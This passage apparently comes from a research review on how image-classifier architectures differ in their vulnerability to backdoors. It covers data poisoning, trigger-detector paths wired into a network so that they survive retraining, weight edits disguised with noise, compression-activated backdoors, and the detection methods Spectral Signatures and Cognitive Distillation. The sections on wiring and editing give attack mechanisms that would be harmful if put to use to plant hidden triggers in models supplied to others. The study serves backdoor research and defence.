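Abad and colleagues took VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet networks already trained on ImageNet and retrained only the final fully connected layer and the batch normalisation layers. They report training 11,120 backdoored networks, with five runs for every combination of settings. They formally define poisoning as adding triggered images to the training set, but in the experiments they replaced clean images with triggered ones, which makes almost no difference at poisoning rates of 2% or less.

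VGG-19 was usually the easiest to backdoor, especially on CIFAR-10. With a black patch in the bottom-right corner, it always had the highest attack success rate of the four networks, even at the lowest poisoning rate of 0.5%. ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet reached similar levels as the poisoning rate rose. AlexNet was generally the hardest to backdoor on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and MNIST.

Even within one study, the ranking changed with the position of the patch. Small black or white patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images worked on AlexNet but failed on VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet.

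Abad and colleagues also used a different training algorithm for VGG on Tiny ImageNet. Adam, which they used everywhere else, gave a clean accuracy of only about 37%, so they switched to stochastic gradient descent, which raised it to about 72%.

The filters were frozen and could not adapt to the trigger, so VGG's high attack success rate suggests that its existing features happened to detect the patch well. VGG may lose this advantage when every network can learn new filters.

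Attack success fell most for sample-specific triggers in this setting. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the highest attack success rate (ASR) was 99% for BadNets, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. ImageNet training does little to develop features that detect faint noise or slight warping, and the frozen layers could not develop them later.

Abad and colleagues conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch, although all their experiments used pretrained networks. *TrojanZoo* tested this directly and found a small effect. Training from random weights instead of retraining a clean network raised the ASR of BadNets from 72.4% to 76.9%. For TrojanNN, an attack that designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons, the ASR rose from 91.5% to 98.9%. The pretrained networks in that test had more than a few trainable layers, so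 frozen filters are more likely to hinder a backdoor than pretrained weights themselves.

### Does size explain VGG's vulnerability?

Abad and colleagues attribute VGG's vulnerability to its capacity. VGG has the most neurons of the four networks, and they argue that larger networks can encode more patterns in their weights, even patterns that appear in only a small part of the training data. But their own set-up counts against this explanation, because training on poisoned images can store new information about the trigger only in the trainable parameters.

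The number of trainable parameters follows from the layer sizes. In PyTorch's standard version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation, the 16 convolutional layers have 5,504 channels in total. Each channel has a learned scale and a learned shift, which makes 11,008 parameters. For a task with ten classes, the final layer has 4,096 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 40,970 parameters. The total is 51,978. The same calculation gives these figures for all four networks:

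| Network | All parameters | Trainable in batch normalisation | Trainable in fully connected layers | Total trainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 139.6 million | 11,008 | 40,970 | 51,978 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.2 million | 151,424 | 20,490 | 171,914 |
| GoogLeNet | 5.6 million | 14,560 | 10,250 | 24,810 |
| AlexNet | 57.0 million | none | 54,575,114 | 54,575,114 |

ResNet-152 had more than three times as many trainable parameters as VGG-19 but was harder to backdoor at low poisoning rates. AlexNet had about a thousand times as many as VGG-19, because Abad and colleagues retrained its whole classifier, and it was the hardest to backdoor. So a greater capacity to store new patterns did not make these networks easier to backdoor.

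Parameter count matches the ranking only for VGG. AlexNet and ResNet-152 have almost the same number of parameters, yet AlexNet was much harder to backdoor. GoogLeNet has about a tenth as many parameters as ResNet-152, but the two behaved similarly as the poisoning rate rose.

A narrower version of the capacity explanation, based on the number of features the final layer receives, is more plausible. That number is 4,096 in VGG-19, 2,048 in ResNet-152 and 1,024 in GoogLeNet. With more features, it is more likely that some combination of them picks out the trigger, even if the features themselves can't change. This matches VGG's lead over the other two. But AlexNet's final layer also receives 4,096 features, and the attack failed when Abad and colleagues retrained only that layer, so a large number of features is evidently not enough if few of them respond to the patch.

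Networks trained in full are further evidence against a simple effect of size. The ResNet that Tran and colleagues used has 31 convolutional layers with 16 to 64 channels each, and about 0.46 million parameters in total. VGG-11, the smallest standard VGG, has 9.2 million parameters in its convolutional layers alone. The ResNet learned the trigger from fewer images than their VGG did. If that VGG was of standard width, the ResNet was at most about a twentieth of its size.

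The ranking in *TrojanZoo* doesn't follow size either. Standard CIFAR-10 versions of its networks have about 11.2 million parameters for ResNet-18, 9.4 million for VGG-13 and 7.0 million for DenseNet-121. DenseNet is the smallest, but it was more vulnerable than VGG.

Theory supports a connection between backdoors and capacity, but only when capacity is defined more precisely. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a learning problem's memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a classifier could label arbitrarily without changing its answers on ordinary data. A backdoor needs one such group, the images with the trigger.

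For example, suppose that one corner pixel is black in every ordinary image. A linear classifier can put any weight on that pixel without affecting its ordinary predictions, so an attacker can use the pixel as a trigger even if the classifier has very few parameters. A larger classifier with no such freedom in its weights would be safer. Manoj and Blum's measure therefore depends on both the data and the type of classifier, and a count of neurons or weights is a poor substitute for it. The measure also describes only whether a classifier can respond to the trigger while keeping its ordinary predictions, not how many poisoned images a particular network needs to learn to do this.

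### Unfreezing AlexNet

To investigate AlexNet's resistance, Abad and colleagues first retrained only the final layer, and the attack success rate was nearly 0%. They then unfroze the network step by step, from the output towards the input, and repeated the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at each step. They report that the backdoor began to work once the whole classifier could train.

This shows that trainable layers matter, but the paper is unclear about which ones. It reports that ASR surged when the network was "unfrozen up to the 7th parameter". If the numbering follows PyTorch's order, with one set of weights and one set of biases per layer, the 7th belongs to the fourth of AlexNet's five convolutional layers. Parts of two convolutional layers would then also have been trainable, and the network could have adapted some of its filters to the trigger.

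The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the main experiments. In one place it says that AlexNet's convolutional layers stayed frozen and only the classifier was retrained. Elsewhere it says that some convolutional layers were unfrozen, and that this caused AlexNet's clean accuracy of 21.7% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with about 46% with those layers frozen. Under both accounts, AlexNet had far more freedom to learn than the other three networks and was still generally the hardest to backdoor.

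Abad and colleagues recognise that capacity alone can't explain this, and suggest that dropout plays a part. Dropout randomly switches off some units at each training step and leaves them all on during testing. VGG and AlexNet both have three fully connected layers, with 4,096 units in each of the first two. AlexNet applies dropout before the first of these layers, which switches off some outputs of the convolutional part, whereas VGG applies it only to the outputs of fully connected layers.

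If a single convolutional output carries the trigger's signal, dropout will hide it from AlexNet's classifier in many training steps. This could slow the learning of a backdoor when few images are poisoned. Abad and colleagues call this an assumption that needs more experiments. Retraining AlexNet without its first dropout layer would test it directly.

### The size of the first filters

Differences between the networks' first layers are another possible explanation, one that fits most of Abad and colleagues' results. VGG-19 begins with 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time. ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet begin with 7×7 filters that move two pixels at a time, and AlexNet begins with 11×11 filters that move four. Networks whose first layers had smaller filters and moved them in smaller steps were generally easier to backdoor.

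The smallest patch on the CIFAR-10 images, about five pixels wide, would cover 25 of the 121 positions in an AlexNet filter, so the rest of the filter would respond to whatever surrounds the patch. In VGG, several 3×3 filters fit inside the patch and along its edges. If the filters were frozen, a coarse first layer would permanently lose some of this detail.

The effect of patch size on AlexNet is consistent with this. On MNIST, with a white patch in a corner, AlexNet's ASR was around 10% when the patch was 4% or 6% of the image's width, but could reach 80% at 8%. Abad and colleagues also found that patch size mattered more for AlexNet than any other trigger property.

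The first layer could also help explain why studies of fully trained networks find a different order. The ResNets in those studies are usually versions for 32×32 images, which begin with 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, as VGG does. For example, Tran and colleagues' small ResNet follows He and colleagues' design for CIFAR-10, which begins this way. If VGG's finer first layer helps it learn small patches, that advantage would disappear in these comparisons.

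This explanation does not account for AlexNet's vulnerability to patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images. It also rests on four networks that differ in many other ways, including depth. Abad and colleagues compared a 19-layer VGG with a 152-layer ResNet, while *TrojanZoo* compared a 13-layer VGG with an 18-layer ResNet. None of the five studies isolates depth by comparing ResNets of different depths on the same images with the same attack.

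### Networks trained by many parties

Wang and colleagues found ResNet more vulnerable than VGG in federated learning, where many clients train copies of a network on their own data. A server repeatedly averages their changes into one shared network. An attacker who controls some clients can poison their data, but averaging in the honest clients' changes dilutes the effect.

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with a random 10% taking part in each round. They used half of CIFAR-10 and a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Their trigger is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at several scales, added faintly to the whole image. With 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the attack was clearly more successful on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 than on VGG-16 and the vision transformer, where the attack success rate was 76.0%.

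They also measured the poisoning rate the attack needed to reach an ASR of 85%. This compares designs better than measuring the ASR at one high rate, where every attack succeeds. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 needed 5%, the transformer needed about 12%, and VGG-16 also needed substantially more than 5%. The order was similar on the ImageNet classes.

To explain the ranking, Wang and colleagues define a score for a network's sensitivity to a change in its input. It adds up the responses of all the layers, each multiplied by a weight:

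sensitivity = sum over layers of (layer weight × layer response)

The structural compatibility coefficient (SCC) compares the sensitivity to two triggers:

SCC = sensitivity to the fractal trigger / sensitivity to a static trigger

An SCC above 1 means the network responds more strongly to the fractal. Across the architectures tested on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the SCC and the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.91. Wang and colleagues conclude that the SCC can predict how well an attack will work.

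Part of this agreement may be built into the method. The definition of sensitivity gives higher weights to deeper layers and to layers with residual or dense connections, so ResNet and DenseNet would score higher on sensitivity even if their layers responded no more strongly than VGG's. This affects the SCC less, because the same weights appear in the ratio's numerator and denominator and partly cancel. Wang and colleagues' formula for estimating the score in practice also leaves out the layer weights and measures how much the trigger increases the size of the training gradient.

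A more direct problem is that the attack uses the SCC to set the strength of the trigger:

trigger strength = base strength × SCC^γ × frequency window

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the frequency window limits the parts of the pattern that would be most noticeable. Suppose γ is 0.5 and two networks have SCCs of 1.5 and 0.8. With the same base strength, the trigger would be about 37% stronger on the network with the higher SCC, so a higher ASR on that network would be unsurprising, whatever its architecture.

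Another part of the attack has the opposite effect, lowering the base strength for highly sensitive networks, so the overall effect on the ranking is uncertain. Using a trigger of equal strength on every network would remove this problem. The correlation is also based on only a handful of architectures, so one or two unusual networks could change it considerably.

The SCC isn't purely a measure of architecture either. In one experiment, every client had a ResNet-18, and the attacker used the clients' SCCs to choose which ones to control. Without this selection, the ASR fell from 89.2% to 68.3%. Since the design was the same throughout, the differences between clients must have come from something else, such as their data or the state of their training.

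There are other reasons to treat these results cautiously. The paper cites work on adversarial examples that predates ResNet to support its claim that ResNet's skip connections amplify disturbances. Its conclusion also describes a different attack from the one in the experiments. That attack has another name, uses a trigger based on the edges of objects, and has an ASR of 94.5% on CIFAR-10.

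## Backdoors in the wiring or edited weights, and triggers that need no poisoning

An attacker who supplies a finished network, instead of data to train one, can build a backdoor into its wiring or edit its weights to add one. Some attackers don't have to tamper with anything, because training on clean data can leave a network open to triggers that nobody planted. The network's design affects each of these attacks differently, and the ranking of VGG and ResNet in the poisoning experiments does not always hold.

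### A path from the image to a late layer

Bober-Irizar and colleagues add a small trigger detector to a network. The detector takes the input image and sends its output to a late layer. Its output is almost zero for ordinary images, but when the trigger, a 3×3 checkerboard, is present, the output is large enough to outweigh the network's real features.

To survive retraining, the detector has to read the image directly and have no learned weights, because retraining would overwrite those weights and change the output of every convolutional layer. A detector connected to one of those layers would no longer receive the pattern it was built for. The detector must also stay inactive on ordinary training images, because otherwise the remaining layers can learn to cancel it out.

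The researchers compared this attack with data poisoning and hand-editing weights on VGG-11, using CIFAR-10. The attacks only had to cause errors, so success means low accuracy on triggered images, where random guessing would give 10%. For each attack, they trained 50 networks and kept the one with the largest relative drop in accuracy among those with at least 75% clean accuracy.

| Attack on VGG-11 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images |
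|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data (BadNets) | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Extra path | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Before any further training, the backdoor wired in through the extra path worked no better than a poisoned one. When networks trained on German traffic signs were fine-tuned on Belgian ones, the hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one epoch and the poisoned one faded slowly, but the wired-in one remained. It also survived retraining from scratch on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and on the face dataset, where the checkerboard cut accuracy by a factor of roughly eight to ten. In one example, when the trigger was added to photographs of four different people, the network identified them all as Will Smith.

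The attacker could not have chosen Will Smith in advance, because retraining resets which features lead to which class. In another experiment on VGG-11, Bober-Irizar and colleagues connected the detector to a single output instead. The model then assigned all triggered images to the attacker's chosen class, even after retraining. But this variant needs an unusual output layer, which makes it easier to spot.

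### Do existing branches hide an extra one?

VGG-11 is a single chain of layers, so an added path stands out in a diagram of the network. Neural architecture search, in which an algorithm assembles and compares many candidate designs, produces irregular, complex networks, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues expect an added path to be much harder to see in them. The researchers did not test this, and they do not make the same claim about ResNet or Inception.

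The claim would be weaker for those two families. They have many parallel routes, but these follow a regular pattern and none starts at the image, so a connection from the raw image to a late layer would be out of place in either. Bober-Irizar and colleagues propose, as one defence, rejecting any architecture with such a direct connection, which would exclude none of the standard designs.

People who inspect a network without such a rule may still miss the addition. A survey by Childress and colleagues describes a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted sub-network. It reports that Langford's wired-in backdoor had an attack success rate of 96.2% after a full reset of the weights and retraining on clean ImageNet images, while the rate for a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. The survey also reports that a commercial scanner had flagged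 suspicious branches in models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

*BadRes* hides the attack by altering one of the network's existing residual connections, so there would be no extra path to find. But its experiments used vision transformers, which also contain residual connections, so the results do not show how well the attack would work on a ResNet.

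### Designs that are vulnerable without a detector

An architecture can also be unusually easy to attack even if no part of it is malicious. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022) looked for such designs among 15,625 small networks, all built from 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions, average pooling and skip connections. In its scenario, the attacker publishes the architecture and the victim trains it on clean data. The attacker then trains a separate network, the trigger generator, which makes a different trigger for each image.

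Training every candidate would have taken too long, so the researchers scored each design while its weights were still random, estimating how readily a generator would learn to control it. On 900 randomly chosen designs, this score closely tracked the attack success rate but had little relation to clean accuracy, so picking a network for its accuracy would not help a user avoid the vulnerable ones.

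They compared the design they found with ResNet-18 and two random designs from the same collection. For the last column of the table, they trained a new copy of each network, starting from different random weights, and attacked it with the old trigger generator.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR on a retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Searched design | 94.3% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
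| | ResNet-18 | 96.1% | 59.7% | 31.2% |
| | Random design I | 91.9% | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| | Random design II | 92.1% | 47.0% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Searched design | 71.5% | 61.0% | 49.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 78.1% | 53.5% | 44.4% |
| | Random design I | 67.1% | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| | Random design II | 67.2% | 47.2% | 39.2% |

ResNet-18 had an ASR of nearly 60% on CIFAR-10 with clean data, untouched weights and a standard architecture. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from the generator, which the attacker fits to one trained network, much as with adversarial examples. The results on retrained copies are better evidence about the architecture, because the copies share only their architecture and training data with the original. On CIFAR-10 the searched design was about twice as vulnerable as ResNet-18 by this measure, but on CIFAR-100 the gap was only five percentage points.

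To find out what made the design vulnerable, Pang and colleagues tried all 32 combinations of 1×1 and 3×3 filters on five of its connections. The ASR ranged from 48% to 87%, while clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 95%. In the most vulnerable version, replacing one 1×1 convolution with a 3×3 convolution lowered the ASR from 87.1% to 48.5% and clean accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. They suggest that certain combinations form shortcuts for recognising trigger patterns, but they did not identify the mechanism.

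If that result is reliable, a change far smaller than the difference between VGG and ResNet can nearly halve an attack's success rate (ASR). Some of the variation may be chance, though. The most vulnerable version is probably the same network as the searched design in the main experiment, since both have a clean accuracy of 94.26%, but its ASR was 87.1% in one experiment and 81.5% in the other.

### Triggers in ordinary networks

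Standard networks have similar weaknesses even when no attacker was involved in their design or training. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 such networks and found 315 working triggers, which they call natural backdoors. They searched for each trigger by adjusting a pattern to send as many images as possible to a target class while changing the images only slightly. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a patch of about 22×22 pixels, less than 1% of the image, sent 93.8% of the validation images to the target class.

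The table gives ASRs for seven of their CIFAR-10 networks. Each is the highest ASR across the five or six target classes they tried. A moving patch changes pattern and position from image to image, and an input-aware trigger also changes shape.

| Network | Fixed patch | Moving patch | Input-aware | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 94% | 98% | 77% | 66% | 27% |
| VGG-13 | 95% | 95% | 79% | 94% | 34% |
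| ResNet-18 | 95% | 90% | 50% | 61% | 19% |
| ResNet-34 | 90% | 85% | 58% | 62% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 81% | 49% | 62% | 22% |
| GoogLeNet | 91% | 94% | 66% | 98% | 36% |
| Inception-v3 | 76% | 77% | 37% | 95% | 30% |

VGG was more susceptible than ResNet to the moving patch and, by a wide margin, to input-aware triggers. The gap for input-aware triggers also appears among the study's CIFAR-10 networks outside the table, with an average ASR of 74% for four more VGGs and 50% for two small ResNets. Most poisoning studies that train every layer find ResNet more susceptible, so a design that is relatively hard to poison can still be easy to fool after clean training.

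The two Inception networks behaved differently. Inception-v3 had the lowest ASR of all 20 CIFAR-10 networks for fixed patches and for input-aware triggers, while GoogLeNet was close to the VGGs for moving patches. Both Inception networks were highly susceptible to blended triggers, but so were ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, with ASRs of 98% and 94%. The low figures for the three ResNets in the table therefore do not represent the whole family.

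Training can also matter more than design. The study includes two VGG-11 networks from different sources, both with batch normalisation. Triggers that change the colour style of the whole image, as a photo filter does, had an ASR of 94% on one and 30% on the other. The study includes only one network of most designs, so differences of ten or twenty points between families could also come from training.

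### Transfer within and across families

If a family's design creates its own weaknesses, a trigger found in some members should work on other members and fail on other families. Tao and colleagues tested this by making triggers on two networks from one family and applying them to the rest. For each family, they made one trigger that changes a limited number of pixels and one that changes the style of the whole image. They made each in a universal version, which causes images from every class to be classified as the target, and a label-specific version, which only has to cause images from one class to be classified as another.

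| Networks used to make the triggers | Same family | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 and VGG-16 | High ASR | Much lower, except for the label-specific pixel trigger |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | Reasonable ASR on ResNet-34 | Low on VGG-11 and VGG-13; both pixel triggers still worked well on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 |
| DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169 | Higher ASR | Lower, except for the label-specific pixel trigger |

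The label-specific pixel trigger is the clear exception, because it worked across all three families. Tao and colleagues conclude that it exploits something in the training images. Their main transfer test used classes 5 and 3, which are dog and cat in CIFAR-10's standard order. If the family tests used the same pair, the exception is unsurprising, since dogs and cats look alike and a small change to the image may be enough to make any network confuse them.

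The ResNet triggers also worked on VGG-19, but not on the two shallower VGGs. Tao and colleagues suggest that the triggers exploit features that larger networks tend to learn. If so, the relevant property is network size rather than shortcut connections.

In the main test, the researchers made each trigger using VGG-13, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet together. Most of these triggers had an ASR above 70% on networks not used to make them. The universal style trigger was the weakest, with an ASR of around 50% on ResNet-34, DenseNet-169 and Inception-v3. The researchers conclude that the dataset is the main cause of natural backdoors and that architecture matters less.

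This is convincing evidence that networks trained on the same images share weaknesses. Each family may also have weaknesses of its own, which a trigger made on three families at once would not reveal because it has to use what they have in common. The VGG triggers that worked only on VGG suggest that such weaknesses exist, but their effect may be no larger than that of the training settings. When Tao and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 with smaller batches, the ASRs of the existing triggers fell by around 20%.

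### Editing the weights of a finished network

An attacker who edits weights directly does not need the network to learn the trigger, so the main difficulty is adding the backdoor without damaging ordinary predictions. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) edit only the fully connected layers, not the convolutional ones. They find a faint pattern that shifts the features in a particular direction, and edit the classifier so that this shift favours the target class. They add random noise to the same weights to disguise the edit.

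They tested three networks: a small one with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The last column gives the ASR after 20 epochs of fine-tuning the fully connected layers on a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR | ASR after fine-tuning |
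|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | above 99% |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| | Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | above 99% |
| SVHN | Small network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| | Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | Small network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
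| | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| | Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

ResNet-18 lost between 7.0 and 9.1 percentage points of clean accuracy, while the transformer lost at most 1.4. A buyer who knew a ResNet-18's usual accuracy might notice such a loss. On GTSRB, the ASR had standard deviations of 24 to 29 points between runs, so the ranking of the three networks there is unreliable.

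The shape of the classifier is unlikely to explain ResNet's larger loss. Both networks end in a single fully connected layer, which receives 512 features in ResNet-18 and 384 in the transformer. Their training was very different. The transformer started from ImageNet weights and trained for up to 50 epochs, while ResNet-18 trained for at most 20. It reached only 86.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.4% for the ResNet-18 in *TrojanZoo*. A less accurate network probably has more images close to the boundary between two classes, where a small edit can change the prediction. Repeating the attack on a pretrained ResNet-18 would show how much of the loss is due to its design.

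### What the undetectability theorem requires

Choudhary and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the edited network from a harmless one, even with full access to the weights. The harmless network is the original with only the random noise added. Telling the two apart then amounts to deciding whether a set of n random vectors comes from

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

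The first distribution is noise of equal strength in every direction. The second has extra variance, θ, along a hidden direction v that uses only k of the d coordinates. Each sampled vector corresponds to the edited weights of one unit. Theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem when θ is small compared with k√(log d / n).

The proof requires a classifier made of a fixed number of fully connected layers. It also requires the original network to separate the classes by a clear margin on almost all images, so that the noise alone does not change its predictions. VGG, ResNet, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3 all end in fully connected layers, so they meet the first requirement. The proof does not depend on the layers before the classifier, so shortcut connections and Inception modules do not affect it. The margin depends on the individual trained network, and the researchers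 checked it only on the three designs they tested.

The guarantee also applies only as the layers become very wide, and there is good reason to doubt that it covers the networks in the experiments. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d is 512, k is 22 and n is 10, so k√(log d / n) is about 17. The reported θ is at least 419 times k, or about 9,200, which is more than 500 times as large. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their settings fit the theorem because θ/k does not increase systematically with d across the three networks. But three networks with different designs are too few to establish such a trend, and even an established trend would not extend the guarantee to a network of fixed size.

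With these numbers, about 95% of the variance in the edits lies along a single direction. A defender who had the original weights could subtract them and find that direction with standard methods. Defenders usually don't have them, which makes the task harder, but the theorem is supposed to hold even for those who do.

### Backdoors that compression switches on

Edited weights can also contain a backdoor that stays inactive until the user compresses the network, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits, so tests on the full-precision version don't reveal it. Earlier studies observed this with reduced precision and pruning. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) shows that it can also happen with low-rank compression, which splits a weight matrix into simple components and discards the weakest.

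They also calculate how much the weights must change before a prediction can change. Suppose the final layer receives a list of features z, and the score of the correct class exceeds the next highest by a margin m. The smallest change to the layer's weights that closes the gap has size

m / (√2 × ‖z‖),

where ‖z‖ is the length of z, the square root of the sum of its squared values. If m is 4 and ‖z‖ is 10, the result is about 0.28. Compression that changes the layer's weights by less than this in total, measured in the same way, cannot alter the prediction for that image. With low-rank compression, the prediction flips when the discarded components contributed more than the whole margin.

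The formula applies to the final layers of VGG, ResNet and Inception. For earlier layers, the exact result requires the later layers to be reversible near their current values. Convolutions and skip connections fit this framework, but pooling and replacing negative numbers with zero discard information. In networks that use these operations, the calculation gives only an upper limit on the smallest change needed. Evans and Tanner derive a looser guarantee that covers any architecture and changes in several layers at once. It depends on the margin and on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Both vary between trained networks, so the theory does not rank the three families.

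## Detecting backdoors across designs

A network with a backdoor usually performs normally on clean images, so a defender has to look for other signs of tampering. A defender who trains a network on untrusted data can search that data for poisoned images, but one who receives a finished network without its training data has to judge from the network alone whether it contains a backdoor.

Network design affects the detection of poisoned images and backdoored networks differently. To find poisoned images, a defender compares a single network's responses to different images, so success depends on how clearly that network separates the trigger from ordinary features. To find backdoored networks, the defender compares networks with one another, but two clean networks of different designs may differ more than a clean and a backdoored network of the same design.

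### Spectral Signatures

Tran and colleagues' method, Spectral Signatures, uses the features that a late layer computes for each training image. Suppose an attacker adds planes with a trigger to the training set and labels them as birds. The network relies on the trigger to classify these planes as birds, so their features share a component that the features of real birds lack. The defender looks for that component as follows:

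1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Record the features of every image with a given label, and subtract the class average from each.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred features vary most, called the top singular vector.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average in that direction: score = ((features − class average) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
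6. Do the same for every class, then retrain the network from new random weights.

A defender who expects up to 500 poisoned images removes 750 from each class. On CIFAR-10, this discards 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean.

The method is guaranteed to work if the poisoned images' average features are far enough from those of the clean images in the same class. If D is the distance between the two averages, p is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, the condition is

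D² ≥ 6σ²/p.

With 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, p is 1/11 and the guarantee requires a distance D of at least 8.1σ. With 250 poisoned images, it requires at least 11.2σ. The method can also work at smaller distances. The network's design can affect both D and σ, because both describe its learned features. When Tran and colleagues applied the method to raw pixels, ordinary variation between images hid the trigger.

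### Spectral Signatures on ResNet and VGG

Tran and colleagues used features from the second-to-last residual block of their small ResNet, where the method removed the most poisoned images on average. The table compares 18 attacks on each network with 500 poisoned images, the only count for which they report VGG results.

| | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images left, out of 9,000 | 19 | 47 |
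| Attacks with no poisoned images left | 11 | 13 |
| Most images left in one attack | 7 | 23 |
| ASR before removal | 89.8% to 99.9% | 82.9% to 99.9% |
| ASR after retraining | 0% to 8.2% | 0% to 7.2% |

The method worked on both designs. Even the highest rates after retraining were not concerning, because networks trained on clean data made the same mistakes about as often. Two of the VGG retraining results are identical to ResNet results for 250 images. This may be a copying error, but it does not affect the counts of remaining images.

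Of the 47 images that the method missed on VGG, 44 came from three weak backdoors, each with an ASR below 90%. Likewise, on ResNet with 250 poisoned images, the method missed 57 of them for the weakest attack, which had an ASR of 74.2%. A partly learned trigger probably changes the network's features less. VGG's slightly worse result may therefore be because it learned some triggers less well, not because its features tend to hide them.

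### Cognitive Distillation

A defender can also measure how much of an image a network needs for its prediction. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, introduced a method called Cognitive Distillation, which searches for the smallest part of the image that produces the same output. It gives each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1, replaces pixels with low values by a random colour, and adjusts the mask to minimise

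change in the output + α × size of the mask + β × roughness of the mask.

A clean image of a horse usually needs a mask that covers much of the horse. A triggered image needs a mask that covers only part of the trigger, so an unusually small mask is suspicious. This test also works for triggers that cover the whole image. On ResNet-18, Huang and colleagues cut eight such triggers down to about 40% of the image, and the attacks remained almost as successful.

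Detection was measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and below 50%, clean images tend to get more suspicious scores than poisoned ones.

The table gives the AUROCs that Huang and colleagues measured for Cognitive Distillation and Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned. They used WaNet's warping to poison the data but not its modified training procedure, and made the warping stronger so that the attack would work.

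| Attack | Cognitive Distillation: VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | Spectral Signatures: VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 21.4% | 99.5% | 26.5% |
| Blended | 97.5% | 99.9% | 73.7% | 22.6% | 96.2% | 38.6% |
| Label-consistent | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 46.5% | 39.2% | 39.3% |
| WaNet trigger | 96.7% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 53.9% | 99.8% | 94.8% |
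| Average of 11 attacks | 95.9% | 99.1% | 95.8% | 34.8% | 92.3% | 63.6% |

Cognitive Distillation detected backdoors well on all three designs, except for the Blended attack on GoogLeNet. PreAct-ResNet-101, which is much deeper than ResNet-18, had the lowest average AUROC of the five networks tested on CIFAR-10, at 90.3%, and only 74.1% for BadNets. The gap between the two ResNets is larger than the gap between ResNet-18 and either VGG-16 or GoogLeNet, so the differences do not follow design family.

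Part of the variation may come from the settings. Huang and colleagues used the same α for every network on CIFAR-10, but networks can differ in the typical size of their class scores, which changes the balance between preserving the output and shrinking the mask. Results also depend on which output the method preserves. When it preserved GoogLeNet's last-layer features instead of its class scores, the AUROC rose from 73.7% to 88.6% for Blended but fell from 96.3% to 81.9% for BadNets.

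A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because clean images outnumber poisoned ones by 19 to 1. For the WaNet trigger on ResNet-18, the AUROC was 95.7% but the average precision was only 37%, compared with an average precision of 94% for the same attack on GoogLeNet. Average precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds.

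### Two opposite results for VGG

Spectral Signatures removed nearly all the poisoned images on VGG in Tran and colleagues' study, but it did worse than guessing on VGG-16 in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the defender not knowing which class the attacker targeted. The original method avoids this problem by removing the most extreme images from every class. But an AUROC for the whole training set compares scores across classes, so clean images from a class with widely spread features can score higher than poisoned images from the target class.

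The poisoned share of the target class is also larger, at about a third if all 2,500 poisoned images carry the same target label, compared with an eleventh in Tran and colleagues' test. A large poisoned group pulls the class average towards itself. Ignoring the spread within each group, a poisoned image's score is about 100 times that of a clean image when the poisoned share is an eleventh, but only four times when it is a third.

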